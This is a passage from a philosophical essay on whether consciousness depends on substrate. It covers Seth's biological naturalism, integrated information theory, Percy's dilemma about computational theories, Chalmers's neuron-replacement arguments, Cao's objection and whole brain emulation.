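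Even if the theory is right, a laptop can evaluate the formula for adding two waves to far more digits than a brain could use. Miller and his colleagues argue for waves on the grounds that electric fields can coordinate millions of neurons quickly and with little extra energy. They also write that consciousness depends less on particular receptors or types of cell than on how the waves are organised. So the theory gives no reason to think that only neurons could be conscious. Whether a program that calculated the waves would be enough depends on whether consciousness requires the waves themselves.

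### Seth's biological naturalism

The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks calculating them would not be enough. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth (2025) argues that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. He thinks a conscious machine would have to be alive in some sense, but it would not have to be carbon-based.

Part of Seth's case is that brains may depend on functions that are not Turing-computable. His examples include continuous variables, randomness and chaos, which digital computers can simulate, but generally not exactly. This claim is much weaker than it sounds, since he rejects only the bold thesis and says his arguments are compatible with the modest physical thesis, which rules out hypercomputers.

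Seth also argues from energy use, drawing on an idea from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Ordinary software is "immortal" because it can outlast any machine that runs it. This requires hardware to use energy to keep every 1 a 1 and every 0 a 0. Seth thinks brains use too little energy to be doing this. He concludes that if they compute at all, their computation is "mortal", meaning that it cannot be separated from the particular tissue that does it.

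Electronics provides an example of such dependence. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to design circuits on reconfigurable chips. Some of the winning designs worked only because of where their parts were placed relative to the chip's power supply, and others worked only at certain room temperatures. Thompson tried to evolve sturdier designs by putting chips in fridges set to different temperatures.

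Thompson's chips show that selection can exploit physical details an engineer would ignore, but an engineer could have built an ordinary circuit to do the same job. Similarly, the efficiency argument gives a good reason to think that brains are not built like laptops, but not that a laptop with enough power and time would be unable to match what they do.

Seth's positive argument is about life and hardly depends on analog processing. On his view, perception is the brain's best guesses about what is causing its sensory signals, and the most basic of these guesses are about the state of the body and help keep it alive. He traces this self-maintenance down to single cells, which constantly rebuild themselves, and concludes that what a brain does can't be cleanly separated from what it is made of. He also appeals to how experience feels. A passage quoted in Noema's *Only What Is Alive Can Be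 Conscious* describes experience as flowing rather than stuttering from one state to another. But a process need not share the features of what it represents. A digital recording of a siren, for example, consists of separate samples but represents a smoothly rising pitch.

Several published replies accept part of Seth's view. In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) welcomes a biological account of consciousness but thinks Seth is wrong to base it on prediction. A male funnel-web spider could keep its life predictable by staying in its den, but then it would never mate. Animals act to get things done, whether or not the results surprise them. If this is right, Seth needs some other link between life and experience.

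Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that engineers could build most of the features Seth lists. Analog chips that run in continuous time already exist, and Hinton proposed mortal computation with industrial uses in mind. A biological naturalist must therefore either accept that machines with these features might soon be conscious or keep changing the requirements to properties engineers have not yet copied. Kleiner suggests defining biological naturalism instead as the view that no formal description captures what all conscious organisms have in common. This would avoid the objection, but biological naturalists could then no longer say precisely what consciousness requires.

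In *Consciousness Is Not Computation*, Ruffini replies that brain rhythms are computation. By his definition, one system computes another if simplified versions of the two behave identically, so a computer that models the ocean computes the ocean, and the ocean also computes the computer. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a Turing machine cannot compute brain rhythms. But it doesn't answer Seth, who can agree that a computer could model a brain in this sense and still deny that the model would feel anything.

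### A storm that leaves no one wet

John Searle pointed out in 1980 that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched. The computer has states that represent clouds and rain, but it contains no water. A system can simulate a process by representing how it unfolds, but it implements the process only if it has the states and causal transitions that make up that process.

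For some processes, however, a good simulation is also the real thing. A contributor to the discussion of *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* points out that a simulated calculator really adds and multiplies. According to Chalmers, this is because some properties, such as adding but not wetness, depend only on the pattern of cause and effect among a system's parts, and a simulation can share that pattern. He uses a thought experiment in which chips gradually replace a person's neurons to argue that consciousness is also such a property.

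Analog computation falls between these examples. Suppose a laptop simulates the slide rule. It stores the logarithms of 2 and 3 as 0.301 and 0.477, adds them to get 0.778, and converts the sum to 6. The laptop has really multiplied 2 by 3 by adding logarithms, but it has not put two lengths end to end. It therefore has what consciousness needs if consciousness depends on the function or on the method of adding logarithms, but not if consciousness depends on physical magnitudes that combine directly, however many digits the laptop uses.

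Seth's argument and that of Milinkovic and Aru both need something like the requirement about magnitudes. That requirement is coherent, and making a simulation more accurate could not satisfy it. But it is hard to defend as a claim about computation, because it makes consciousness depend on what carries the numbers rather than on the operations performed on them.

Seth says that a simulated brain would be guaranteed to be conscious only if computation is enough for consciousness, which is the point in dispute. He is right, but the fact that a simulated storm makes nothing wet doesn't settle the dispute either. It counts against consciousness in a simulated brain only if one already thinks that consciousness is like wetness, rather than like arithmetic, which a computer really does when it simulates it.

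Much of what conscious minds do is like arithmetic, in that simulating it amounts to doing it. A simulated brain connected to a camera and a robotic arm would really recognise a cup and pick it up. But we identify an experience by how it feels, not by what it achieves, so experience could still depend on a material. The main difficulty with comparing consciousness to rain, which makes nothing wet when simulated, concerns what people say about their experiences. An accurate simulation of someone with toothache would also complain of the pain, and the same pattern of causes would produce the complaint. If the simulation feels nothing, then that pattern is enough to explain the complaint in both cases, and whatever makes only the person's complaint true adds nothing to the explanation. That is possible, but it would be odd if our beliefs about our own pain had so little to do with what makes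 them true.

In *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, Klatzmann and Doerig (2026) make the related argument that no experiment could reveal a difference in consciousness between a biological system and a machine that processes information in exactly the same way. Researchers recently implanted electrodes in the visual cortex of a blind patient, who then reported seeing simple shapes of light. We believe the patient because reports are our best evidence of experience. If biology did make such a difference, we could never rule out that such a patient is reporting experiences that do not exist. Klatzmann and Doerig accept that biology might still make this difference.

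Klatzmann and Doerig think a biological theory is testable if it says that living tissue processes information in a way machines cannot, and that this affects consciousness. Saying that brains are continuous and computers are not isn't enough, since computers simulate hurricanes well and hurricanes are continuous too. Someone who thinks continuous chaos matters would have to predict, for example, that people lose consciousness when their brain activity enters a certain part of its range, and then show that they do. Klatzmann and Doerig find little evidence so far that any uniquely biological feature is crucial.

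### Integrated information theory

One can deny that digital computers are conscious without appealing to life, analog processing or anything uncomputable. According to integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, an experience is a structure of causes and effects within a physical system. The structure has to be integrated, which roughly means that splitting the system into parts would remove some of its power to affect its own states.

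To measure integration, one calculates how much cutting one part's influence on the rest of the system would change what the system's present state implies about its past and future. One repeats this for every possible cut and uses the cut that makes the least difference. If a network's signals only travel forwards, later units never influence earlier ones, so a cut in that direction changes nothing and the network's integration is zero. A network with feedback can have higher integration, whatever it is made of.

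The standard mathematics of IIT uses units with a finite number of states that change in discrete steps. A Turing machine could do the calculation for any such system, although the number of possible cuts grows so quickly that nobody could finish it for a whole brain. Under IIT, a digital computer could also reproduce everything a person does and says.

IIT nonetheless implies that a conventional computer is not conscious in the way a person is. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), by Graham Findlay, Tononi and colleagues, analysed a very simple computer that simulated a small network of on–off units. The network was integrated, but the computer broke up into many small pieces with little integration, whatever it was simulating. A computer that simulated a brain would represent the brain's feedback loops in its memory without having those loops in its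 circuits. Under IIT, as in Searle's view, simulating a brain is therefore not enough for consciousness. But a digital chip with the right physical connections could be conscious, and Seth notes that on this theory there is nothing special about life.

IIT's supporters often cite the cerebellum. It contains about four-fifths of the brain's neurons, yet people can lose most of it and remain conscious. IIT can explain this, because the cerebellum consists largely of separate circuits with little feedback between them. But other theories can also explain it, for instance on the grounds that the cerebellum's output does not reach enough of the brain.

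In 2019, Doerig and colleagues raised a serious objection to IIT, called the unfolding argument. Suppose a circuit feeds its output back into itself to keep track of whether it has received an odd or an even number of 1s. An engineer can handle three inputs without feedback by building three copies of the circuit in a row, each passing its result to the next. The row gives the same answers as the loop. In principle, one could unfold any network with feedback in this way for any fixed length of time, though it might need an enormous number of units. IIT implies that the unfolded version is not conscious at all, even if it talks about its experiences just as the original does. Since experiments on consciousness rely on what people report or do, Doerig and colleagues conclude that no experiment could show that IIT is right about such a case.

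Defenders of IIT reply that scientists can test the theory on human brains, where they can check reports against physical structure, and then extend it to systems whose reports they have no independent reason to trust. Scientists do extend well-tested theories to cases they cannot observe, but in human brains, feedback, continuous voltages, metabolism and the right computation all occur together. To justify extending IIT to computers, experimenters would need to separate these features and show that consciousness depends on feedback connections and not on the computation they carry out. Theories that require analog processing face the same problem.

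## Can a theory with these requirements stay neutral about substrate?

Suppose experimenters separated these features and found that people are conscious only because their brains have one of them, such as continuously varying voltages. This would not show that only brains can be conscious, because many other things have such voltages. How neutral the theory could remain about substrate would depend on whether an imitation of the feature is enough and, if it isn't, on what else has the feature itself.

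### Percy's dilemma

Percy argues that a computational theory cannot require such a feature without losing some of its neutrality. The argument takes up only a few sentences of an appendix. Spelled out, it goes roughly like this:

1. According to a computational theory, any system that runs a certain algorithm is conscious.
2. Suppose the algorithm involves exact real numbers, true randomness or something else that a Turing machine lacks.
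3. Either a close enough approximation to this feature would do, or the system needs the feature itself.
4. If an approximation would do, a Turing machine can simulate the algorithm, so any material from which one can build a universal computer could support consciousness.
5. If the system needs the feature itself, materials that lack it cannot support consciousness, however cleverly someone arranges them.
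6. So either the theory is Turing-simulable after all, or it is less neutral about substrate.

Percy thinks computational theories have two attractions besides their neutrality about substrate. An algorithm helps to explain what a system does, and a theory based on algorithms seems to count some physical systems as conscious without also counting rivers and cities. Percy argues that every current computational theory must weaken at least one of these attractions. Theorists might hope to avoid this by allowing algorithms that no Turing machine could simulate, but the dilemma is a reason to think this would make their theories less neutral.

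Step 3 covers every possibility, but "close enough" has to mean close enough for consciousness, which nobody can measure directly. The noise argument shows only that an approximation can be close enough to reproduce everything a brain reliably does.

Step 4 assumes that simulating the algorithm amounts to running it. People who compare consciousness to a rainstorm deny this, and so do those who think consciousness needs physical magnitudes that combine directly. For example, the blog post *Is machine consciousness impossible?* (2026) accepts that a computer could approximate the brain's continuous processes as closely as anyone likes, and doubts that consciousness depends on the remaining difference. But it maintains that a simulated brain is not the real thing. On this view, someone can accept that a brain is fully Turing-simulable and still deny that a laptop could be conscious.

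Step 5 is true, but "less neutral" could mean that a theory rules out ordinary laptops or that it rules out everything except animals.

### Four grades of neutrality

It helps to separate four kinds of theory, from the most neutral to the least:

- On a *computer-neutral* theory, any universal computer could be conscious, given enough memory and the right program.
- On an *organisation-neutral* theory, any system whose parts affect one another in the right way could be conscious, including an analog one.
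- On a *process-bound* theory, only certain kinds of physical process will do, such as electromagnetic waves or quantum collapse.
- On a *life-bound* theory, only living tissue will do.

Integrated information theory allows a system made of any material to be conscious if it is organised in the right way. But a computer could not become conscious just by running the right program, because the theory makes consciousness depend on the machine's physical connections. Seth's view ties consciousness to life.

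Percy defines substrate neutrality to mean that any material will do if it meets the minimum mechanical standards for carrying the algorithm's pattern of cause and effect. This is organisation-neutrality, and Percy gets from it to computer-neutrality by pointing out that simple parts such as NAND gates can run any Turing-simulable algorithm. If the algorithm is not Turing-simulable, only the step to computer-neutrality fails, and the definition still applies.

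No algorithm works in every material or every place. Percy observes that a laptop still works when carried into another room but would not work at the centre of the sun.

### An oracle made of anything

Copeland's wide mechanism, which holds that the brain may be some kind of oracle machine, is the clearest example of a theory that gives up only computer-neutrality. Copeland's *Turing's O-machines, Searle, Penrose and the Brain* (1998) starts from three familiar positions: the brain might be a computer equivalent to some Turing machine, it might not be a computer but still be perfectly simulable by a Turing machine, or it might do things that no computing machine can simulate. Copeland adds two more: the brain might be an oracle machine, or it might be something that an oracle machine could simulate but a Turing machine could not.

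Copeland argues that functionalism would be vindicated if the brain were an oracle machine. A description of an oracle machine, like that of a Turing machine, leaves out the hardware. It specifies which questions go into the oracle and which answers come out, but not what is inside. If having a mind required consulting the halting function at a certain step, no laptop could have one, whatever its program. But a neuron, an electric charge or a computer orbiting a black hole would do equally well as the oracle if it gave the right answers.

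Copeland also thinks Searle's Chinese Room fails against this kind of functionalism. The argument depends on a clerk who can carry out every step of the program with paper and pencil, and no clerk can do an oracle's work that way. This is true of the original story, but Searle could put the oracle in the room as a black box. The clerk would copy symbols onto a slip, post it through a slot and read off a 0 or a 1, and would still not understand Chinese. Whether that matters depends on the same dispute as before, about whether we should look for understanding in the clerk or in the whole system.

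A theory that would accept any oracle is of little use to someone who wants to build a conscious machine if no oracles exist. If gravitational collapse turned out to be the only uncomputable process in nature, every conscious system would need it, and wide mechanism would in practice exclude as much as a process-bound theory. If physicists then found another process that gave the same answers, a wide mechanist would accept it as a substitute, but someone who thinks that consciousness *is* gravitational collapse would not.

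A substrate-neutral theory can also require continuous processing. Chalmers usually describes a system's organisation as a set of parts, each with finitely many states, and rules for how those states change. *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* points out that the states could easily be real numbers instead, and that equations for continuous change could even replace the step-by-step rules. Chalmers regards it as largely a matter of terminology whether the result still counts as computation. Any material with suitable continuously varying quantities, such as voltages, fluid pressures or chemical concentrations, could have such an organisation. Requiring continuity would therefore exclude digital computers but allow many devices that are nothing like brains.

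By contrast, a theory that requires an actual quantum event is process-bound, because a device that produced the same results in another way would by definition not meet the requirement. Percy's word "weakened" is therefore right for both cases, but the loss is small for the wide mechanist and large for the quantum theorist.

### What a digital computer already has

Even a theory that requires the feature itself, rather than a simulation of it, may not exclude digital computers, because they may have the feature or be able to get it.

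True randomness is easy to supply, if quantum events are random. An engineer can connect a quantum source to a computer and let programs use its bits. Chatbots usually choose among likely next words with pseudo-random numbers. Someone could replace those numbers with quantum bits, and the chatbot would go on writing in the same way. If true randomness were the only thing the chatbot lacked, this change would make it conscious, which is hard to believe. A theorist could reply that the chance events have to happen inside the parts that do the processing. But transistors have thermal noise, and an engineer could build circuits in which that noise sometimes determines the output.

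Exact real numbers, if they exist in nature, are even easier to find, and a brain has them only if a laptop does too. If physical quantities have infinitely many digits, so does the voltage on every transistor, and if Gisin is right that they don't, then no quantity in a brain does either.

One reply is that a laptop has exact voltages but doesn't use them. Suppose a digital circuit treats anything above 0.6 volts as a 1. If one of its voltages drifts from 0.93 to 0.91, the circuit's output stays the same. In an analog circuit that adds two voltages, the same drift in one of them would lower the output by 0.02 volts. By the standard of the noise argument, only the analog circuit uses the difference.

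Theorists have good reason to require that a conscious system use its exact values, not just have them. Every rock and computer has exact values, so having them would not distinguish conscious systems from anything else, and unused digits would not help explain what a conscious system does. But brains cannot use the distant digits, because noise swamps them, so a requirement to use every digit would exclude people. Requiring a system to use continuous variation, to whatever precision noise allows, avoids both problems. Brains and analog chips meet this requirement, and ordinary digital circuits do not.

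Any computer with sensors and motors can interact with its surroundings, and a program does so if its inputs depend on its earlier outputs. As far as anyone knows, no computer has access to uncomputable functions. But Copeland suggests that if physicists found a process that no Turing machine could simulate, engineers might one day build it into a machine as an oracle. If the process worked in warm brain tissue, engineers could presumably reproduce it eventually.

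| Feature | Can a digital machine approximate it? | Could a digital computer have the real thing? | Grade of neutrality if the real thing is required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncomputable functions | Only for finitely many cases | Not with any known physics | Organisation-neutral |
| Exact real numbers | Yes, for any finite time | It has them if anything does, but does not use them | Organisation-neutral, but brains cannot use the distant digits either |
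| True randomness | Yes, in its effects | Yes, from a quantum source | Computer-neutral, if an added source counts |
| Interaction | Yes, with simulated surroundings | Yes, through sensors and motors | Computer-neutral, if the computer is connected to the world |

The last column gives the most neutral version of each requirement. A theorist can always adopt a stricter one, for example that the randomness must come from a living synapse. But the restriction on materials then comes from requiring a living synapse, and the theorist needs a separate argument for that.

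### Replacing a brain with chips

Even if an approximation would be good enough for behaviour, the claim that it would be good enough for consciousness needs further support. The best-known argument is in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995), which defends the principle of organisational invariance. This principle states that if a system is conscious, any other system with the same organisation has experiences of exactly the same kind. "Organisation" here means the pattern of cause and effect among the system's parts, described in enough detail to determine everything the system is disposed to do.

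The argument starts by supposing the opposite:

1. Suppose that a silicon system, Robot, has the same organisation as Chalmers but no experience.
2. One could get from Chalmers to Robot in small steps, each time replacing a neuron with a chip that responds to its neighbours in the same way.
3. Somewhere along the series, experience either vanishes suddenly or fades.
4. If it vanishes suddenly, replacing one neuron could switch off a whole field of experience, and putting it back could switch it on again. No known law of nature works like that.
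5. If it fades, some system in the middle has faint experiences but insists that they are vivid. Chalmers calls this system Joe. At a basketball game, Joe admires the bright red and yellow uniforms while experiencing only a tepid pink.
6. Joe reasons perfectly well, and it is implausible that a rational, conscious being could be so wrong about its own experience.
7. So Robot is probably conscious after all.

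Searle had imagined a patient in Joe's position who knows that something is wrong. The patient wants to cry out "I'm going totally blind", but hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that the brain has nowhere to hold the patient's new belief that something is wrong, because the remaining neurons are doing just what they did before and nobody thinks the chips hold it.

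The philosopher Andreas Mogensen makes a better objection in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*. He assumes that consciousness has vague boundaries and that the neural activity behind it is holistic in a certain way. If both assumptions are true, the systems in the middle need not have faint versions of ordinary experiences. There may be no fact about whether some of them are conscious, just as there may be no fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald. This avoids both a sudden disappearance and a deluded Joe. The drawback is that a brain could go from definitely conscious to not conscious at all while the person talked throughout as if nothing had happened.

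Chalmers's second argument does not need a long series. In it, surgeons install a silicon copy of a small neural circuit next to the original, with a switch that controls which one is in use. If the two circuits gave rise to different experiences, flipping the switch repeatedly would make an apple look red, then blue, then red again. But the person would never notice, because the rest of the brain would carry on exactly as before. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than the story about Joe. He adds that the molecular details of our brains change constantly, so if experience depended on them, it might be changing like this all the time.

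### Replacing quantities with rounded numbers

The same reasoning can test whether experience depends on precision. Suppose surgeons replace the continuously varying strength of one synapse with a digital value of sixteen digits, then do the same to the next synapse, and so on until every quantity in the brain is digital. They then make repeated passes through the brain, making all the values a little coarser each time.

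Suppose the strengths of matching synapses vary by 8.3%, as Bartol and colleagues found for their sizes, and rounding errors act as independent noise. Storing each strength in steps of 1% would then raise the total variation from 8.3% to 8.305%. Steps of 10% would raise it to about 8.8%, and steps of 50% would double it to about 17%.

With steps of 1%, everything the person does is something they might have done anyway. If their experience has already faded, they are as badly wrong about it as Joe. With steps of 50%, they may start to forget things or see less well, and their experience may change too. Functionalists can accept this, because the person's functioning has also changed, and the person might notice and complain. This supports the view that rounding doesn't harm experience as long as it doesn't harm function.

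Even if going from continuous to digital is a change in kind rather than degree, the surgeons convert one synapse at a time, so there are brains in which a tenth or half of the synapses are digital. Anyone who thinks that continuity matters has to say what those people experience.

These thought experiments support organisation-neutrality more directly than computer-neutrality. The chips are separate devices that affect one another as neurons do, while an ordinary computer runs a program on a few processors. Chalmers addresses this difference with another series, which starts with a tiny clerk doing the work of each neuron. Neighbouring clerks then merge, one at a time, with each remaining clerk keeping written records for all the neurons it handles, until a single clerk does everything. Chalmers thinks the experiences would survive, and would belong to the whole system rather than the clerk.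 A supporter of integrated information theory would say that the mergers destroy the physical feedback loops on which experience depends. But the person's reports would stay the same throughout, so this supporter also has to explain what happens to experience at the intermediate stages.

### Cao's objection that such parts could not exist

All of this assumes that a chip could do what a neuron does. Chalmers considers the possibility that neurons compute functions that no Turing machine can. In that case no digital chip could replace them, but the principle of organisational invariance would still hold, because it applies only to systems with the same organisation. Like the wide mechanist's position, it would be neutral about substrate in principle but give no reason to think that a laptop could be conscious.

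Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, reaches a similar result without appealing to anything uncomputable. Cao argues that what a part has to do limits what it can be made of, and that neurons do much more than fire. They respond to gases such as nitric oxide, which spread through tissue regardless of where the synapses are. Molecules that help supply a cell's energy also act as signals between cells, and cells called astrocytes help regulate synapses. As Campero and colleagues explain the objection, a replacement neuron would need a sensitivity to many chemicals that varied from place to place and depended on its own history, and it would have to keep rebuilding its connections.

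Cao concludes that the laws of nature may leave few or no alternatives to biological materials. The argument doesn't make the material important in itself. For example, a brain's greyish-pink colour is irrelevant to its functions, but there is plausibly no set of green materials that could do everything a brain does, so a green duplicate may be impossible. Campero and colleagues give a similar example, although they do not use it against functionalism. We breathe out carbon dioxide, which is a gas, but a silicon duplicate of a person would breathe out silicon dioxide, which is sand.

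Cao says explicitly that this is compatible with organisational invariance. Mogensen likewise says the principle could be true even if only things made of neurons, glia (the brain's support cells) and the like could have the required organisation. Someone could therefore accept the principle and still expect every conscious being to be biological.

Some people thought the replacement technically impossible. Chalmers replied that some systems surely allow gradual replacement, and that it would be arbitrary if the principle were true only of those. This is a fair defence of the principle. But his argument is about what can happen under our laws of nature, so if those laws rule out both Joe and Robot, he has not shown that any silicon system would be conscious.

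The problem is more serious if more of a neuron's activity counts as its function. Cao quotes the philosopher Chirimuuta, who observes that living things keep working despite constant disturbance. The patterns that matter may therefore exist at a middle scale, like the spiral of a tornado, which persists while the air in it changes. If so, a replacement could omit much of the chemistry. Cao doubts that such patterns would be enough for a whole mind, but is agnostic or even optimistic about narrow abilities, some of which artificial networks already reproduce well.

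The objection is also strongest against the systems in the middle of the series. A chip surrounded by living tissue has to detect and release real nitric oxide, but chips with only other chips as neighbours can exchange numbers that represent the gas. A complete replacement therefore avoids much of the chemistry, though it still has to calculate the effects in time. Cao points to the enormous amount of computation needed to simulate just two proteins interacting for less than a millisecond, and suggests that gaps in efficiency could add up until some simulations were physically impossible in the time and space available. This would limit what anyone could build without limiting what a Turing machine could compute.

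### Levels and degrees of objection

To separate these issues, Campero and colleagues sort objections to digital consciousness by level and degree of force. The level depends on whether the objection concerns the functions a mind computes, the algorithm it uses or its physical make-up. A first-degree objection is that consciousness depends on something besides computation, though digital consciousness remains possible. A second-degree objection is that digital consciousness would be very hard to achieve, and a third-degree objection is that it is impossible. Campero and colleagues classify the requirements discussed here as follows.

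| What consciousness is said to require | Level | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| An ability that no Turing machine has | Functions | 3 |
| Chaotic coupling with the world | Functions | 3 |
| Interaction, or correct timing | Algorithm | 1 |
| Analog processing | Algorithm | 3 |
| Biological complexity, as described by Cao or Seth | Physical make-up | 2 |
| Quantum properties | Physical make-up | 1 or 3 |

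The degree for quantum properties depends on the details. If consciousness needs quantum computation, for example, the degree depends on whether a quantum computer counts as digital. A requirement for true randomness alone would be of the first degree, because a digital computer can use a quantum source of randomness.

The table shows how strong each objection is meant to be, not how well it succeeds. The objection from chaos belongs in the third degree only if no Turing machine could approximate the coupling, and there is no good reason to believe this for any finite time. Campero and colleagues also write that analog computers can solve certain equations that digital ones cannot, citing a theorem by Pour-El and Richards, but the theorem does not show that anyone could build such a computer.

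Exact real numbers don't have their own row because they could go at any level. A theory might claim that brains use them to compute functions that no Turing machine can compute, that the mind's algorithm has to be continuous, or that experience depends on a brain's exact physical state. The third claim is untestable, but people who switch between the three can make it seem as respectable as the second.

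An objection to digital consciousness can be high in degree without implying a low grade of neutrality about substrate. If consciousness needs analog processing, digital consciousness is impossible, but a wide range of materials could still support consciousness. Campero and colleagues note that neuromorphic AI would remain possible. Cao's objection is lower in degree, but it might mean that only animals are conscious.

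### Digital AI

If approximations are good enough and running a simulation is enough to implement the algorithm, digital hardware is no obstacle to consciousness. Whether an AI system was conscious would then depend on whether it ran the right algorithm, and theories disagree about which algorithm that is. None of the four features would help decide between these theories, because a digital system can approximate or acquire every aspect of them that a brain has been shown to use.

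If consciousness needs analog processing, no program on a conventional chip could be conscious, however intelligent it became, though a later version running on analog hardware might be. A company could then change whether its products were conscious by changing its chip supplier, without changing what the products said about themselves.

Most people who study digital consciousness seem to think it is possible. In early 2025, Caviola and Saad asked 67 researchers and forecasters how likely it is that computer systems with subjective experience are possible in principle, and the median answer was 90% (*Futures with Digital Minds*, 2025). The respondents thought that brain simulations were the most likely to be capable of experience, but that systems based on machine learning would probably come first. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresented people who already took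 the idea seriously, so the 90% is weak evidence about what experts in general believe.

### Brain emulation

These questions bear more directly on brain simulation, because its designers want to copy what a brain does without first understanding which parts of it matter. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) examined the idea of scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model that behaves in essentially the same way. They base this on the physical Church–Turing thesis, and add that even if the thesis is true, the computation may not be feasible.

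Conscious Entities' *Whole brain emulation* (2008), a blog post about the roadmap, quotes its assumption that brain activity is either Turing-computable or has uncomputable aspects with "no functionally relevant effects on actual behaviour". The second option makes the assumption much easier to accept, because distant digits of real-valued quantities and uncomputable sequences of chance events could exist in the brain without affecting an emulation's success. The blogger still doubts the assumption but admits to having no rigorous case against it.

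Sandberg and Bostrom accept that brains are probably chaotic, since even three connected neurons can be. If so, no emulation would match the original for long. They propose a weaker standard, much like Chalmers's, under which the model's errors only have to be smaller than the brain's own noise.

Sandberg and Bostrom see a bigger risk that brains lack what they call scale separation, a cut-off below which small-scale details don't affect the larger pattern. An engineer can predict what a computer will do from its 0s and 1s, without following individual electrons. Predicting a turbulent fluid requires simulating everything down to the smallest eddies, because it has no such cut-off. If brains have none either, they say, whole brain emulation is infeasible. They think there may be a cut-off at the level of synapses or chemical concentrations, but in some experiments stimulating a single neuron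 influenced an animal's decision, which shows that small causes can have large effects.

How hard it would be to emulate a brain depends heavily on where the cut-off is. Storing one byte for each synapse would take at most about 10¹⁵ bytes, or a million gigabytes, while storing one for each atom in the brain would take about 10²⁶ bytes, a hundred billion times as much. If Cao is right about how closely the brain's chemistry and its signals are bound together, the cut-off may be well below the level of synapses. Emulation would then be much harder than its supporters hope, even though every part of the brain is Turing-simulable.

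Copying a brain's behaviour would not guarantee copying its experience. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an individual brain emulation, which behaves like one particular brain, from a mind emulation, which also has the experiences that brain would have had. They set aside the philosophical question of how to achieve a mind emulation, but suggest that simulating every particle in a brain would plausibly be enough, even if consciousness depends on quantum physics. That is right on a computer-neutral theory, which would probably require far less detail, but wrong on a process-bound theory, because simulating a collapse does not make one happen. People who held a process-bound theory and wanted to survive as emulations would need hardware in which the process really happens. In the extreme case, they would need an atom-for-atom copy of the brain, which Sandberg and Bostrom describe as a "somewhat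 inflexible and very particular kind of emulating computer".
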